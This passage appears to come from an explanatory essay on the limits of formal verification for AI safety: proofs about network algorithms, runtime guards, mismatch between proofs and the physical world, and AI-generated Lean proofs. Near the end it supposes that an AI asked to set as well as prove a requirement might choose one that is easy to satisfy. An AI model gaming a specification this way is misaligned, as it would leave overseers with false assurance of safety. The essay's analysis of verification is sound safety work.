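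Gross and colleagues' transformer, with about 8,300 parameters, appears to be the largest model with a guarantee proved from an account of its whole algorithm. The taxiing network in the 2026 verification competition has 203,000 parameters, but its verification problems concern linear bounds in separate regions, not an algorithm. A language model with a billion parameters is about 120,000 times as large as the transformer, and its task cannot be defined as simply as "return the largest number".

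### Is there a short program to find?

Copying a network's weights into a file and writing out the multiplications turns it into a Python program, but that program is no easier to verify than the network. Extraction is useful only if it finds a shorter or more regular description, and for much of what large models learn, such a description may not exist. Recognising a pedestrian, for example, may depend on many weak cues, each with exceptions, and a faithful program would have to include them all.

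Tegmark and Omohundro agree that language models' inner workings look too messy to verify easily, which is one reason they want to replace the models with code. They are hopeful because researchers have found circuits that recur across networks and have sometimes divided a network into modules. The successful extractions support this hope for tasks that already had short algorithms, but they are weak evidence about tasks for which no programmer has found one.

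The requirement may also depend on only a small part of what the model has learned. A guard like the one Platzer describes can reject unsafe braking commands without any description of the network that issued them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes such runtime checks alongside proofs completed in advance. A guard works well where a simple rule can identify an unsafe action. For a camera network, the guard would still need a reliable distance measurement.

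### Proofs about the physical world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to symbols, which may not match the world. Engineers used formal verification to look for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, according to one analysis Dickson cites. Eliminating every software failure would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

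The difficulty is greater for some of the dangers that Tegmark and Omohundro want to prevent, such as a machine that makes DNA for a new virus. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what the virus would do requires simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading project simulated 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. Even with a perfect model, engineers would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and a buyer would need to know that the machine matched the one in the proof.

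A reader's comment on Dickson's essay replies that the proposals are narrower than this. Proving that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens requires a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulation of the body. That specification is realistic, but it doesn't protect against harmful sequences that aren't on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Seshia, also don't require certainty about the world. Their framework has a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, and the proof holds relative to the model. The proof can either show that harm is impossible or set an upper limit on its probability. Dickson's objection still applies to the probabilities, because a wrong model can make a dangerous event look rare.

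The objection is more damaging for some systems than for others. A model of the braking car's motion fits on one line, engineers can measure the car's brakes, and a monitor can compare its movement with the model. No comparable model or monitor exists for the effects of a chatbot's answer on everyone who might read it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

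### When AI systems write the proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were generating the code and proving it correct. AI systems have since become much better at proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released complete proofs of all ten results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs.

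Finding the solutions would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in computation, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure doesn't include writing the Lean proofs. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

This weakens the old objection that formal proofs take too much expert labour. An AI system could probably now do much of the work that Michaud and colleagues did by hand for the adder, and help prove the theorems behind a controller's safety case. AI can also help build verification tools, as Vibecheck's second place in the 2026 competition suggests.

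But the mathematical problems came with precise statements that mathematicians had long agreed on. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. A car's requirements are harder to settle. If an AI system had to propose a requirement as well as prove it, it could choose one that is easy to satisfy, like the cruise-control requirement whose triggering condition apparently never arose. Tegmark and Omohundro's decision to leave the specification to people therefore matters more as proofs become easier to produce.

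Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't extract a program from a large network either. Gross and colleagues' bounds were loose because nobody could explain how the errors in different parts of the network combine. More skilful provers could help only if such an explanation exists and they find it. If an AI system proposed a short program for a large network, engineers would still have to run the program instead of the network or bound the difference between the two.
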